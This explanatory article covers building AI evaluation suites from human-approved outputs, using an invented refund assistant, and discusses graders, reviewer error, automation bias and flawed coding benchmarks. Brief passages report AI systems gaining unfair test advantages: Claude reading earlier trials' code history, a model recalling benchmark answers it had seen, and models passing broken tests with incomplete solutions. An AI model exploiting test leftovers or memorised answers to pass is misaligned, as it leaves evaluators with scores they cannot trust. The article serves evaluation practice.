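# Building AI evaluation suites from human-approved outputs and diagnosed failures

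## How a deployed AI system is reviewed and tested

An AI evaluation suite is a maintained collection of test cases that developers run against an AI system to check whether it does its work acceptably. Developers can invent the cases before release, and can also take them from the system's deployment, the period when real users use it for real work. In many workplaces, a person reads the system's output before anyone acts on it, then uses it unchanged, edits it, or rejects it. An organisation that records these decisions can build tests from them. Approved outputs serve as examples of acceptable work, and rejected outputs serve as examples of failures to guard against once someone has worked out what went wrong.

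Human review of deployed AI systems is common, but tests built from it are less so. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners and interviewed 20 teams about AI agents, which are systems in which a language model calls software tools and works through a task in several steps. Of the 31 respondents who described how they evaluate a deployed agent, 74% relied on people checking the outputs. Yet 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of tasks with expected outputs and used user feedback, monitoring and live comparisons of two versions instead. Four of the other five had built a test set from material they already held, such as logs and support tickets. The researchers conducted the survey and interviews between April and November 2025 and relied on their own professional networks to find participants, so the percentages are a rough guide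 at best.

In this invented example, an online shop receives refund requests by email. An AI assistant looks up each order, searches the shop's policies and drafts a reply, producing 10,000 drafts a month. Staff read every draft and approve, edit or reject it. The assistant cannot send replies or pay out money on its own.

### The parts of a test

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines the terms for this kind of testing. A *test case*, which Anthropic also calls a task, is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. For the shop, the inputs are a customer's email and the order data and policies that the assistant can consult, and the success criteria state what an acceptable reply must contain. Each attempt at the case is a *trial*. Language models can produce different text from the same input, so developers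 run several trials. The *trace* is the complete record of one trial, including tool calls, intermediate results and the final text.

The *outcome* is the state of the real or simulated world when the trial ends. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent's last message says that the flight is booked, and the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A *grader* scores some aspect of the trial and can be code, another language model or a person.

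One case can have several graders. Anthropic describes an example test in which an agent must handle a refund for a frustrated customer. Code checks that the support ticket is closed and the refund processed, and searches the trace for an identity check, a refund of at most $100 and a confirmation message. A language model uses written criteria to judge whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its answer on the policy it had looked up. The example is meant to show the range of possible graders, and Anthropic expects real suites to use fewer. The shop's assistant only writes drafts, so its graders check the draft and the tool calls made to produce it, as there is no refund in a database to inspect.

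The model and the software around it pass or fail as a unit. A new prompt or a reorganised policy library can break the shop's assistant as easily as a new model can.

Developers use test cases to measure improvement and to catch regressions. A *capability test* covers something the system often gets wrong, so its pass rate starts low. A *regression suite* holds cases the system already handles, so its pass rate should stay near 100%, and a drop means something has broken. Suppose the shop's staff currently rewrite most drafts that answer requests covering one faulty item, one gift-card purchase and one item past the return deadline. Such a request would make a capability test, while a plain request about a damaged kettle belongs in the regression suite. Anthropic says capability tests can "graduate" into the regression suite once the system passes them reliably. After that, they can reveal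 a decline but no further improvement.

### From fixed bugs to varying answers

Regression suites come from ordinary software development. According to *How SQLite Is Tested*, the developers of SQLite, a database engine, do not consider a reported bug fixed until they have added test cases that would exhibit it. This practice has produced thousands of extra tests, which keep old bugs from returning unnoticed. Before each change to the source code, the developers typically run about 300,000 test cases, which takes a few minutes.

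Such a test is easy to run and interpret because the same input should always give the same output. The refund assistant is harder to test. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness for an agent as often "distributional rather than point-valued". The same request can produce different replies that are equally acceptable, and a test can pass on one run and fail on the next even though nobody has changed anything.

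Because an agent's output varies between runs, the usual approach is to test how often it passes. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) formalizes this. An ordinary test asserts f(x) = y, meaning that input x gives exactly output y, and one run is enough to check it. An agent test instead asserts P[f(x) ⊨ φ] ≥ θ, meaning that the probability that the output meets the acceptance criterion φ is at least some threshold θ. A regression has occurred when p_new < p_base − δ, where p_base and p_new are the pass rates before and after a change and δ is the smallest drop that matters. If there are too few trials to tell a real drop from chance, Bhardwaj's verdict is "inconclusive" rather than pass or fail.

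More reliable test results cost more because they require more runs. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a drop of ten percentage points takes about 100 trials per case, if the developer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop. Fifty cases then need 5,000 runs, which he prices at $25,000 to $75,000 for complex agents that cost $5 to $15 a run. His own 7,605 experimental trials cost only $227, or about three cents each, and at that price 5,000 runs would cost about $150. Testing an assistant that drafts short emails probably costs near the low end of this range.

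The best way to summarise repeated trials depends on how failures affect the user. If the system passes a case with probability p on each trial, independently, the chance that at least one of k trials passes is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which developers call pass@k. The chance that all k pass is p^k, which they call pass^k. With p = 0.75 and k = 3, pass@k is about 98% and pass^k is about 42%. Pass@k is useful when a programmer can try three suggestions and keep the one that works. Anthropic recommends pass^k for agents that face customers, who expect a good answer every time.

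Repetition doesn't solve the other difficulty, which is that many different replies can be right. Comparing a draft word by word with a reference answer (a known acceptable output) can rank a wrong answer above a right one. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) illustrates this with summaries of the Apollo 11 mission. A summary that puts the astronauts on Mars shares most of its wording with the reference, so it would score higher on word overlap than a correct paraphrase. Likewise, a refund reply with the wrong amount would score well if its wording matched the reference. Graders for such replies have to check the facts that matter, such as the amount and the deadline, and allow the wording to vary.

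The source of the expected answer also matters. Some tools write regression tests automatically by recording what a program currently does, which assumes that the program is correct. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models wrote tests from faulty code. The tests inherited the faults, and the share of faults they detected fell from 25% to about 14%. With approved drafts, a person has at least looked at the behaviour before it becomes the standard, which is an advantage if the reviewer was paying attention.

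### Two review records and the tests they become

Below are two complete records from the shop, both for requests that arrived on 13 April.

| Field | Kettle | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| Input | "My kettle came with a cracked lid. I want my money back." | "The coat doesn't fit. I haven't worn it. Can I get a refund?" |
| Retrieved policy | Damaged goods: full refund within 30 days of delivery; no return needed under $50 | Holiday purchases: full refund on unused goods within 60 days of delivery |
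| Tool calls | Order lookup: $34, delivered 1 April. Policy search: "damaged item" | Order lookup: $120, delivered 3 March. Policy search: "return unworn item" |
| Model and prompt version | Model release of 2 March, prompt 14 | Model release of 2 March, prompt 14 |
| Draft | Apologises twice, confirms $34 to the original card, tells the customer to keep the kettle | Confirms $120 once the coat arrives back |
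| Decision | Approved after editing | Rejected |
| Edit | Second apology deleted | None; staff wrote a new reply offering store credit |
| Reason | None given | "Too late, 30-day limit" |
| Later outcome | Refund paid, no further message | Customer accepted the credit |

The last row records what happened to a real customer afterwards, which is different from the outcome of a trial, and staff may not learn it for weeks. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, provides a common format for the technical fields. It has names for the messages that go into a model, the tool calls and their responses, and any evaluation score.

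A developer can turn the kettle record into a test with little work. They save the email, the order data and the policy text, keep the edited reply as a reference answer, and write a rule that the draft must offer $34 and must not ask for the kettle back. Deleting the apology was a matter of taste, so it doesn't need a check. If the assistant passes repeated trials, the developer adds the case to the regression suite.

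The coat case takes longer because the reviewer's reason explains that the draft was wrong, but not what caused the error. Someone has to read the trace, which shows that the holiday policy expired on 31 January, the policy search returned it anyway, and the draft followed it. The diagnosis is that the fault began in the search. The test checks that the draft does not promise a cash refund. But if the developer also saves the retrieved policy as a fixed input, every future version of the assistant will receive the expired text, and the test can't show whether the search has been fixed. The search therefore has to run afresh in each trial, while the email and order data stay fixed.

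*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) illustrates the same point with recorded failures of small agents, including one that took the size of a refund from the order number. The software it describes records the input and output of each model call, tool call and routing decision, along with the model version and sampling parameters (settings that control how much the model's output varies). It can then replay some steps from the record and run others live. In all six incidents, tests that ran the affected tool live failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code, while tests that replayed every step failed on both. Chawla and Koul simulated the models and wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together, so the results support the mechanism but don't show how many faults it would catch in real use.

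### Testing, training and auditing

A shop that holds such records can also use them to train the assistant's model to produce more drafts like the approved ones. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of this kind at Airbnb, in which 40 customer support staff annotated more than 5,000 cases during their ordinary work. Staff compared two suggested replies, recorded whether they used one and why, rated the documents the system had retrieved, and flagged missing knowledge. Airbnb retrained its models on these annotations and reports, from its own measurements, that staff adopted 4.5% more of the suggestions and that updates took weeks instead of three months.

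The same records are useful for both training and testing, so they have to be divided between the two. Zhao and colleagues split theirs by date, with 90% for training and 10% for evaluation. Rudd and colleagues likewise insist that evaluation data stay separate from anything the model has trained on, because overlap inflates the scores. If the model has trained on the kettle record, it may pass the kettle test only because it memorized that case. Pasting the approved kettle reply into the assistant's prompt as an example would make the test unreliable in much the same way.

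Auditing means reconstructing what the system did in a particular case, perhaps because a customer disputes a reply or a manager wants to know who approved it. Huo and colleagues advise organisations to keep traces at least for the length of the rollout and to index them by task, date and outcome. An auditor may need any of the shop's 120,000 records a year in its original form, including the thousands of routine ones that no tester would select. A tester can replace the customer's name with an invented one without affecting the test. Chawla and Koul's tool removes secrets and personal data before it stores a record, which is suitable for testing but can leave an auditor unable to tell whose refund it was. Whether the shop or its supplier may use a record for any of these purposes also depends on contract and law.

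## What a human approval shows

The kettle draft is marked "approved after editing" in the shop's records. That entry alone doesn't show what the reviewer did before approving the draft, which a developer needs to know before using it as an example of correct work.

An approval can mean four different things. The reviewer may have checked the draft against the order and the policy and found it correct. They may have noticed a flaw, such as a clumsy sentence, and judged the draft good enough to send. They may have skimmed it and seen nothing to object to, without checking any facts. Or they may have approved it without reading it. A careful reviewer of the kettle draft would have confirmed the price, the delivery date and the rule that cheap items need no return. Someone skimming it would have noticed only that the reply apologised twice. Either reviewer could have made the one recorded edit,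 which deleted an apology.

Other signals in the record help narrow down what an approval shows. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, an order based on reasoning about what each signal rules out, not on measurement.

| Signal | What it adds | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A click on "approve" | Someone had the chance to object | The reviewer may not have read the draft |
| Use without edits | Staff sent the text to a real customer | Little more than a click, if one button both approves and sends |
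| Use after edits | Someone read at least the part they changed | Errors in the parts they left alone |
| Independent agreement of two experts | Two people reached the same verdict separately | Errors that neither knows enough to see |
| A good outcome later | The reply worked in practice | Errors that nobody had a reason to report |

Edited drafts rank above unedited ones because an edit is evidence that the reviewer read the draft. The original draft was probably worse, but the reviewer accepted the edited version.

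### How many approved drafts are wrong

The share of approved drafts that are wrong depends on three numbers. Let *a* be the share of all drafts that are correct, *c* the share of correct drafts that reviewers approve, and *m* the share of wrong drafts that they approve by mistake. Approved drafts consist of correct ones, *ac*, and missed errors, (1 − *a*)*m*, so:

share of approved drafts that are wrong = (1 − *a*)*m* / [*ac* + (1 − *a*)*m*]

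Suppose 90% of the shop's 10,000 monthly drafts are correct, and staff approve 98% of the correct drafts and 40% of the wrong ones. They approve 8,820 correct drafts and 400 wrong ones, so about 4.3% of approved drafts are wrong. If they approve 80% of the wrong ones instead, 800 of the 9,620 approved drafts are wrong, or about 8.3%. Without review, 10% would be wrong, so the less careful staff improve the collection only slightly.

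The approval rate rises from 92.2% to 96.2% when the staff become less careful, so a manager who watched only that number might conclude that the assistant had improved. Rejections are also unreliable, because staff reject 180 correct drafts in both cases. Those drafts make up 23% of rejections by the more careful staff and 47% by the less careful staff.

An average can also hide the difficult cases. If the assistant gets only half of the mixed requests right (those with a faulty item, a gift-card purchase and a missed deadline), about 29% of the replies that the more careful staff approve for these requests would still be wrong. The formula is more useful when applied to each kind of request separately. It covers only the drafts that someone reviews.

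These rates are invented, but *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports a comparable pair. Twelve people with teaching experience reviewed an AI system's scores for 12 teaching videos, along with its explanations. The researchers had replaced some scores with ones at least two points off on a five-point scale. The raters disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors and with 10% of the correct scores. If a neutral response counts as approval and 90% of the outputs are correct, those rates would leave about 6.5% of the approved outputs wrong, and about two-thirds of the rejected ones would be correct. The raters caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. They also knew that the assistant could be wrong, which may have made them more alert than people doing routine work.

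The miss rate probably changes as the system improves. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. The worker stops checking when another minute is expected to save less than a minute of later work. In the paper's example, κ is five minutes, a repair takes ten, and an error that escapes takes 600 minutes to deal with later. A worker who knows the system's true error rate then misses an error in about 0.85% of drafts, whether the system makes mistakes in 10% of them or 2%. That is about 8.5% of the errors at the higher rate and 42% at the lower one. A better system lets this worker finish faster, but no fewer errors escape until the system is so reliable that checking isn't worth the time.

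A worker who trusts the system too much does much worse. Under the same assumptions, someone who believes the error rate is 1% when it is 10% would miss about 85% of the errors. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked figures in short financial briefs. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures than it did with the true rate, and it passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. He used one model with explicit costs, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about people.

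### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions and discount information that contradicts them. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali, et al., 2025) describes a randomized trial designed to measure it among physicians using a language model. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that the trial had 44 participants, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and were free to consult or ignore GPT-4o's suggestions. One group had error-free suggestions, while the other had suggestions with clinically significant errors inserted by the researchers. About 70% of the participants consulted the model. Those exposed to the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, despite their training.

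*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

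*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much lower figure. In its pathology experiment, experts estimated whether the proportion of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement. The 560 include cases in which the advice was right, so the 7% is not a miss rate. The experts had also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, unlike staff who open a finished draft.

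Automation bias seems to depend a good deal on who the participants are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that matched their jobs. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. When the AI advice was wrong on an easy item, the West Point group's odds of following it were about 60% lower.

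*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports some reassuring evidence from a trial of PreA, a chatbot that assisted ordinary medical consultations. The researchers could not reliably distinguish the clinical notes of physicians who had its help from those of physicians who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, though it doesn't show how often physicians would catch a wrong suggestion. Like these physicians, the shop's staff know their job and deal with real cases. But they also read thousands of similar drafts a month, most of them correct, and I expect that to make them less careful.

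Measured approval rates from deployed agents are mostly very high. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests for permission to run a command, but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. These are decisions about actions, not finished work, and Anthropic published them to promote a feature that replaces most of the requests. The 97% doesn't prove carelessness, since careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were harmless. Some approvals involve no human decision. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it even more freedom. A log that records those actions as "approved" should also record that nobody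 reviewed them.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing outputs alone. For example, a reviewer could not have learned from the coat draft that the policy it was based on had expired.

### Criteria drift and disagreement

The formula assumes that what counts as a correct draft is fixed, but people often work this out while they grade. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They watched nine practitioners build tests for a language model that extracted well-known people, companies and other named things from 100 tweets. The participants marked outputs as good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen suggested criteria and looked for automatic checks that matched their marks.

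Five of the nine participants changed their standards as they graded. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One participant twice marked an output as bad, despite thinking it acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier marks. Consistent grades therefore may not reflect what the grader currently believes.

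The participants were volunteers who used the tool for up to 40 minutes, and the study did not cover a deployed system. Shankar and colleagues suspect that participants would not have settled on fixed criteria even with more time, because they were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw. That is plausible, but Shankar and colleagues didn't test it.

Later work with models found something similar. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), criteria drawn from comparisons of answers during training came to include evidence and practical feasibility, which the original human-written lists had covered less well. But no person changed their mind in that experiment, so it doesn't replicate the human finding. A developer also can't just ask a model to write the criteria in advance, because model-written criteria overemphasise surface features such as format and length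 and neglect unstated requirements such as safety, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026).

*AI Evals*, a practitioners' guide that Shankar co-wrote, recommends reading examples before writing detailed criteria. It describes a support agent that passes refunds to a human, as the policy requires. The reviewer might realise how frustrating customers find this only after reading several conversations. The shop should therefore record the date and the current version of the criteria with each approval, so that staff can regrade the affected cases when the criteria change.

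Reviewers also disagree with each other when they use the same written criteria. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), three reviewers with PhD-level statistical training judged each of 40 analyses produced by AI agents. The average agreement between pairs of reviewers was 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Individual reviewers passed 69% of the analyses on average, while a majority vote passed 78%. Whether an analysis was approved therefore depended partly on who reviewed it and how the researchers combined the votes.

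Agreement is stronger evidence when the reviewers have not seen the same suggestion. Dong and colleagues' raters had an agreement score of 0.38 when they worked without the AI and 0.50 after they saw its scores. Their accuracy also improved, so they were probably agreeing on the right answer in some of these cases, but their later verdicts were no longer independent. Even independent experts can share a gap in knowledge. One biology video placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of the cell cycle, and all 12 raters initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct.

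*AI Evals* recommends letting one domain expert decide what counts as good. This gives a small team a consistent standard, but the team won't learn where other competent people would have decided differently.

### Whether the remedies are good enough

Approvals are too unreliable to copy straight from the log into a regression suite. If the shop picked 200 approved drafts at random, it could expect about nine wrong ones at the lower error rate above and 17 at the higher, and that many faulty standards would cause real trouble in the suite. This is much less of a problem if the shop treats approvals as candidates and checks them again, because it needs only a few hundred cases and has more than 9,000 approvals a month to choose from.

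Suppose a second person reviews 300 approved drafts without seeing the first decision, and has the same error rates as the more careful staff. About 13 of the drafts are wrong, and the second reviewer catches about eight of them but also objects to about six correct ones. Someone then has to settle the disputes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit of 340 statistical claims in which an agent and a human agreed on 86%. A third check of the disagreements found that both had made errors.

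If the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, requiring both to approve cuts the share of approved drafts that are wrong from 4.3% to about 1.8%. If the second reviewer misses 70% of what the first missed, because some errors are hard for anyone to spot, the share falls only to about 3.1%. AI reviewers also share mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine model judges that was worth only about two independent votes.

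Several different AI reviewers can still catch errors that one would miss. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which also accumulate when a developer pools every system's objections. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. In a refund reply, a missing return deadline may likewise be harder to catch than a wrong one.

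The shop can measure its miss rate by seeding the review queue with drafts that contain known errors and blocking those drafts from being sent. Trials of scientific peer review suggest that the miss rate may be high. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites one trial in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and another in which 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. Short training packages produced only modest improvements.

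Once the shop knows its reviewers' error rates, it can estimate the assistant's accuracy from the approval rate *A* by rearranging the earlier calculation:

*a* = (*A* − *m*) / (*c* − *m*)

With *A* = 92.2%, *c* = 98% and *m* = 40%, this gives 90%. It also gives 90% for the less careful staff, whose approval rate was 96.2% and miss rate 80%, so it removes the misleading rise in approvals. Small errors in the inputs can change the estimate a lot when reviewers approve wrong drafts almost as often as correct ones, because the denominator is then small. Measuring a 40% miss rate to within ten percentage points takes about 93 seeded errors, according to the standard sample-size formula that Rudd and colleagues give.

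The weakness of seeding errors is that they may not resemble real ones. Litvak says it is unknown whether his planted errors do, and Dong and colleagues kept only errors that raters could verify from the video. If seeded errors are easier to find than real ones, reviewers will look better than they are. These experiments also don't show whether seeding makes reviewers more careful or only measures how careful they already are.

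Warnings about particular outputs may help more directly. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on the average rating from three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which helped.

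*Recorded reasons.* A short reason, such as "amount and deadline checked" or "tone is fine", can show what the reviewer checked, which a click cannot. But asking for reasons only when staff reject a draft could make approving easier than rejecting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. The shop could instead ask for reasons on a random sample of both approvals and rejections, so that neither is consistently less work.

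Waiting a few weeks can expose errors that every reviewer missed, but only if the shop checks the right outcome. Rudd and colleagues warn that user feedback tends to over-represent bad experiences, and many errors produce no complaint. If staff had approved the coat draft, the customer would have received $120 in cash and had no reason to write again. The shop would find that mistake only by comparing the refunds it paid with the policies in force at the time.

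## Turning approved outputs into tests

An approved draft answered one customer's request, so a developer who turns it into a test has to decide which of its features every good answer needs and which are just wording or habit. Researchers have also built public tests of programming ability from approved work, and those tests show how easily this decision goes wrong.

### The procedure

For the shop, the conversion takes seven steps.

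1. Select approvals by kind of request. If the developer drew only on the commonest emails, damaged items would fill the suite. The selection also needs approved refusals, because a suite made only of refunds would favour an assistant that refunds everyone. Anthropic had to strike this balance when it tested web search in Claude, which should look up the weather but answer from memory who founded Apple. On size, Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, suggests 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run on every change. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50. Both figures are advice, without measurements behind them.

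2. Remove duplicates. The developer should group cases by the rule that decides the answer, since a cracked kettle and a chipped mug are the same case if both depend on the rule for damaged goods under $50. If 40 of 200 cases repeat that rule, one fault in it can cost 20 percentage points. Two or three versions are still worth keeping if customers worded them very differently, because understanding the email is part of the task.

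3. Have a second reviewer confirm the approval without seeing the first decision. Anthropic's standard for a good case is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and many approved outputs will not meet it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) gives a rare measurement. METR, which studies the capabilities of AI models, asked software maintainers (the people who decide which changes enter a project) to review 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68%. They worked on old code without the usual automated checks, which may have lowered the figure. They also rated the average change about 90% of the way to acceptable, so much of the disagreement probably concerned finishing touches.

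4. Restore what the assistant could see. The test needs the email, the order and the policies as they stood on 13 April, before the reply went out. Today's copy of the order would show a $34 refund and give the answer away. The test also needs the original date. The kettle arrived on 1 April, so an assistant that thinks it is October would correctly refuse the refund and fail the test. Each trial should start from a clean copy, because leftovers can help as well as hinder: in some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes from earlier trials. If the assistant can't safely use a real tool during a test, the developer has to simulate it.

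5. Choose the graders, which depend on how the developer uses the approved reply.

6. Try the graders on answers whose quality is already known. The approved reply must pass all of them, which shows that the case is solvable. The developer then plants one fault at a time, such as $43 instead of $34, and checks that each faulty draft fails. Two or three good replies in quite different words should also pass, because a test can accept the approved reply and reject every other good one. If the assistant later fails every one of many trials, Anthropic's advice is to suspect the test first.

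7. Record versions and origin. The entry should identify the original review record, any edits, the second reviewer, the model, the prompt, the policies and the graders, including the prompt of any model used as a grader. Small changes to any of these can matter. When Commey added general-purpose rules to the user's prompt, one small model went from passing 26 of 30 cases to passing nine, on a test of whether answers cited and followed their sources. He expanded the 30 cases from a handwritten set, so they overlap and the size of the drop is only illustrative.

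### Three tests of one reply

The approved kettle reply reads: "We're sorry the lid was cracked. We'll refund $34 to your original card. You can keep the kettle."

A *reference test* compares each new draft with this text. In a simple version, a draft passes if it contains at least 80% of the reply's 17 different words.

A *property test* checks for features that any good answer must have. Here a draft passes if it contains "$34" and does not contain "send the kettle back".

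An *end-state test* checks the result of the reply. Suppose the assistant can't pay refunds itself, but also fills in a form for staff with the amount, the payment method and whether the customer must return the item. In the test, a script submits the form to a copy of the order system. The draft passes if the copy then shows one $34 refund to the original card and no return request.

The table applies these tests to four new drafts. We assume the shop is willing to offer a replacement as an alternative to a refund.

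| New draft | Good reply? | Reference test | Property test | End-state test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Apologies for the broken lid. You'll get $34 back on the card you paid with. No need to send the kettle back." | Yes | Fails: 41% of the words | Fails: contains the banned phrase | Passes |
| "We're sorry the lid was cracked. Would you like a $34 refund to your original card, or a new kettle? You can keep the old one." | Yes | Passes: 94% | Passes | Fails: no refund until the customer answers |
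| The approved reply with $43 instead of $34, in the text and the form | No | Passes: 94% | Fails | Fails |
| "We'll refund $34 to your original card once you return the kettle," with a correct form | No | Fails: 59% | Passes | Passes |

Each test fails a good reply and passes a bad one. The reference test is the hardest to repair, because lowering its threshold would accept more paraphrases but also more replies with wrong amounts. It works best when only one form of answer is acceptable, as with a product code.

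The property test targets the right properties but uses a poor method to check them. Code can compare the amount with the order total, and a language model can answer a narrow question, such as whether the draft makes the customer return the kettle. Anthropic recommends using code where it is sufficient and a separate model grader for each quality that code can't check. It also suggests letting the grader answer "unknown" instead of guessing.

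Finding the properties takes more thought than writing the checks. Commey breaks a vague requirement such as "accurate" into verifiable statements, such as "every date and number matches its source." For the kettle reply, the developer can ask what made each feature necessary. The $34 comes from the order and the policy, and the permission to keep the kettle comes from the policy. The apology is there for tone. The retrieved policy doesn't mention the original card, so the developer has to find out whether some other rule requires it. If none does, a test that requires replies to mention the card will fail good ones, even though the approved reply mentioned it.

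The end-state test doesn't depend on wording, which is useful when a system acts on its own. Its weakness is that several end states can be acceptable. For the kettle, the developer could accept either a completed refund or an open question to the customer. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers this a better solution for the user, but the airline might disagree. Someone has to decide whose interests should count before calling such a failure unfair.

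Anthropic found that tests requiring an agent to take particular steps in a fixed order are too brittle, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers didn't expect. A developer could write such a test from the trace of an approved run, for example by requiring the system to look up the order and then search the policies. The shop has little reason to care which lookup comes first, though it might well require an identity check before a payment.

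Using several graders catches more kinds of error but also fails more correct drafts. If each of three graders passes 95% of correct drafts and their mistakes are independent, only about 86% of correct drafts pass all three.

### Over-specified tests

An over-specified test fails correct answers because it checks for details the task didn't require. The best-documented cases come from SWE-bench, a programming benchmark released in 2023. It pairs reported problems from 12 open-source Python projects with the code changes that maintainers accepted as solutions. A model receives the report and the original code, then writes its own change. That change must pass the tests that came with the accepted solution without breaking anything that already worked.

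The accepted change was good enough for the maintainers, but its tests were only meant to check that change. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool display Python's type information. The original programmer wrote a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. The name isn't in the report, so a model can solve the problem and still fail. In another, the accepted change fixed three faults in a mathematical function, but the report describes only one. Models often fix that fault, then fail the tests for the other two.

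Both examples come from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified was meant to remove such problems. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, three working independently on each, and kept 500. Its audit, published in February 2026, covered the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported.

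The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems, and OpenAI says at least this share have tests that reject correct solutions. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details, like the function name. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the problem description left out, like the two extra faults. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited. It chose ones that its model often failed, where bad tests are likely to be common. The audit found 82 flawed problems, about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be more among those it didn't cover. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed, partly because maintainers had accepted all the solutions. Their acceptance is good evidence that the solutions worked, but little evidence that the tests would accept a different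 one.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as possibly faulty. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision, and that review put the number of broken tasks at 200, or 27.4% of all public tasks. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%. A separate audit by one person, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the cases were unsolvable.

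OpenAI sorted the flaws into four main kinds, and the shop could make all four when turning the kettle reply into a test. An overly strict test would require the approved wording. An underspecified task would require the original card without giving the assistant any rule about cards. A test with low coverage would check the amount but not the return. A misleading task would include a policy that contradicts the expected answer.

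Broken tasks don't lower every system's score equally. The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, so if 27.4% are broken, these models must pass some broken tasks, amounting to at least 7.7% of the total. Some of these passes come from tests with low coverage, which let incomplete solutions through. Others may come from prior exposure to the answers. In its earlier audit, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description didn't clearly call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. An over-specified test can therefore favor a system that has seen the original answer.

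Tests made from approved work can also pass changes that a reviewer would reject. In METR's main experiment, four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their low acceptance rate for human work. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the reported problem. METR points out that the models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer would normally revise the work. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

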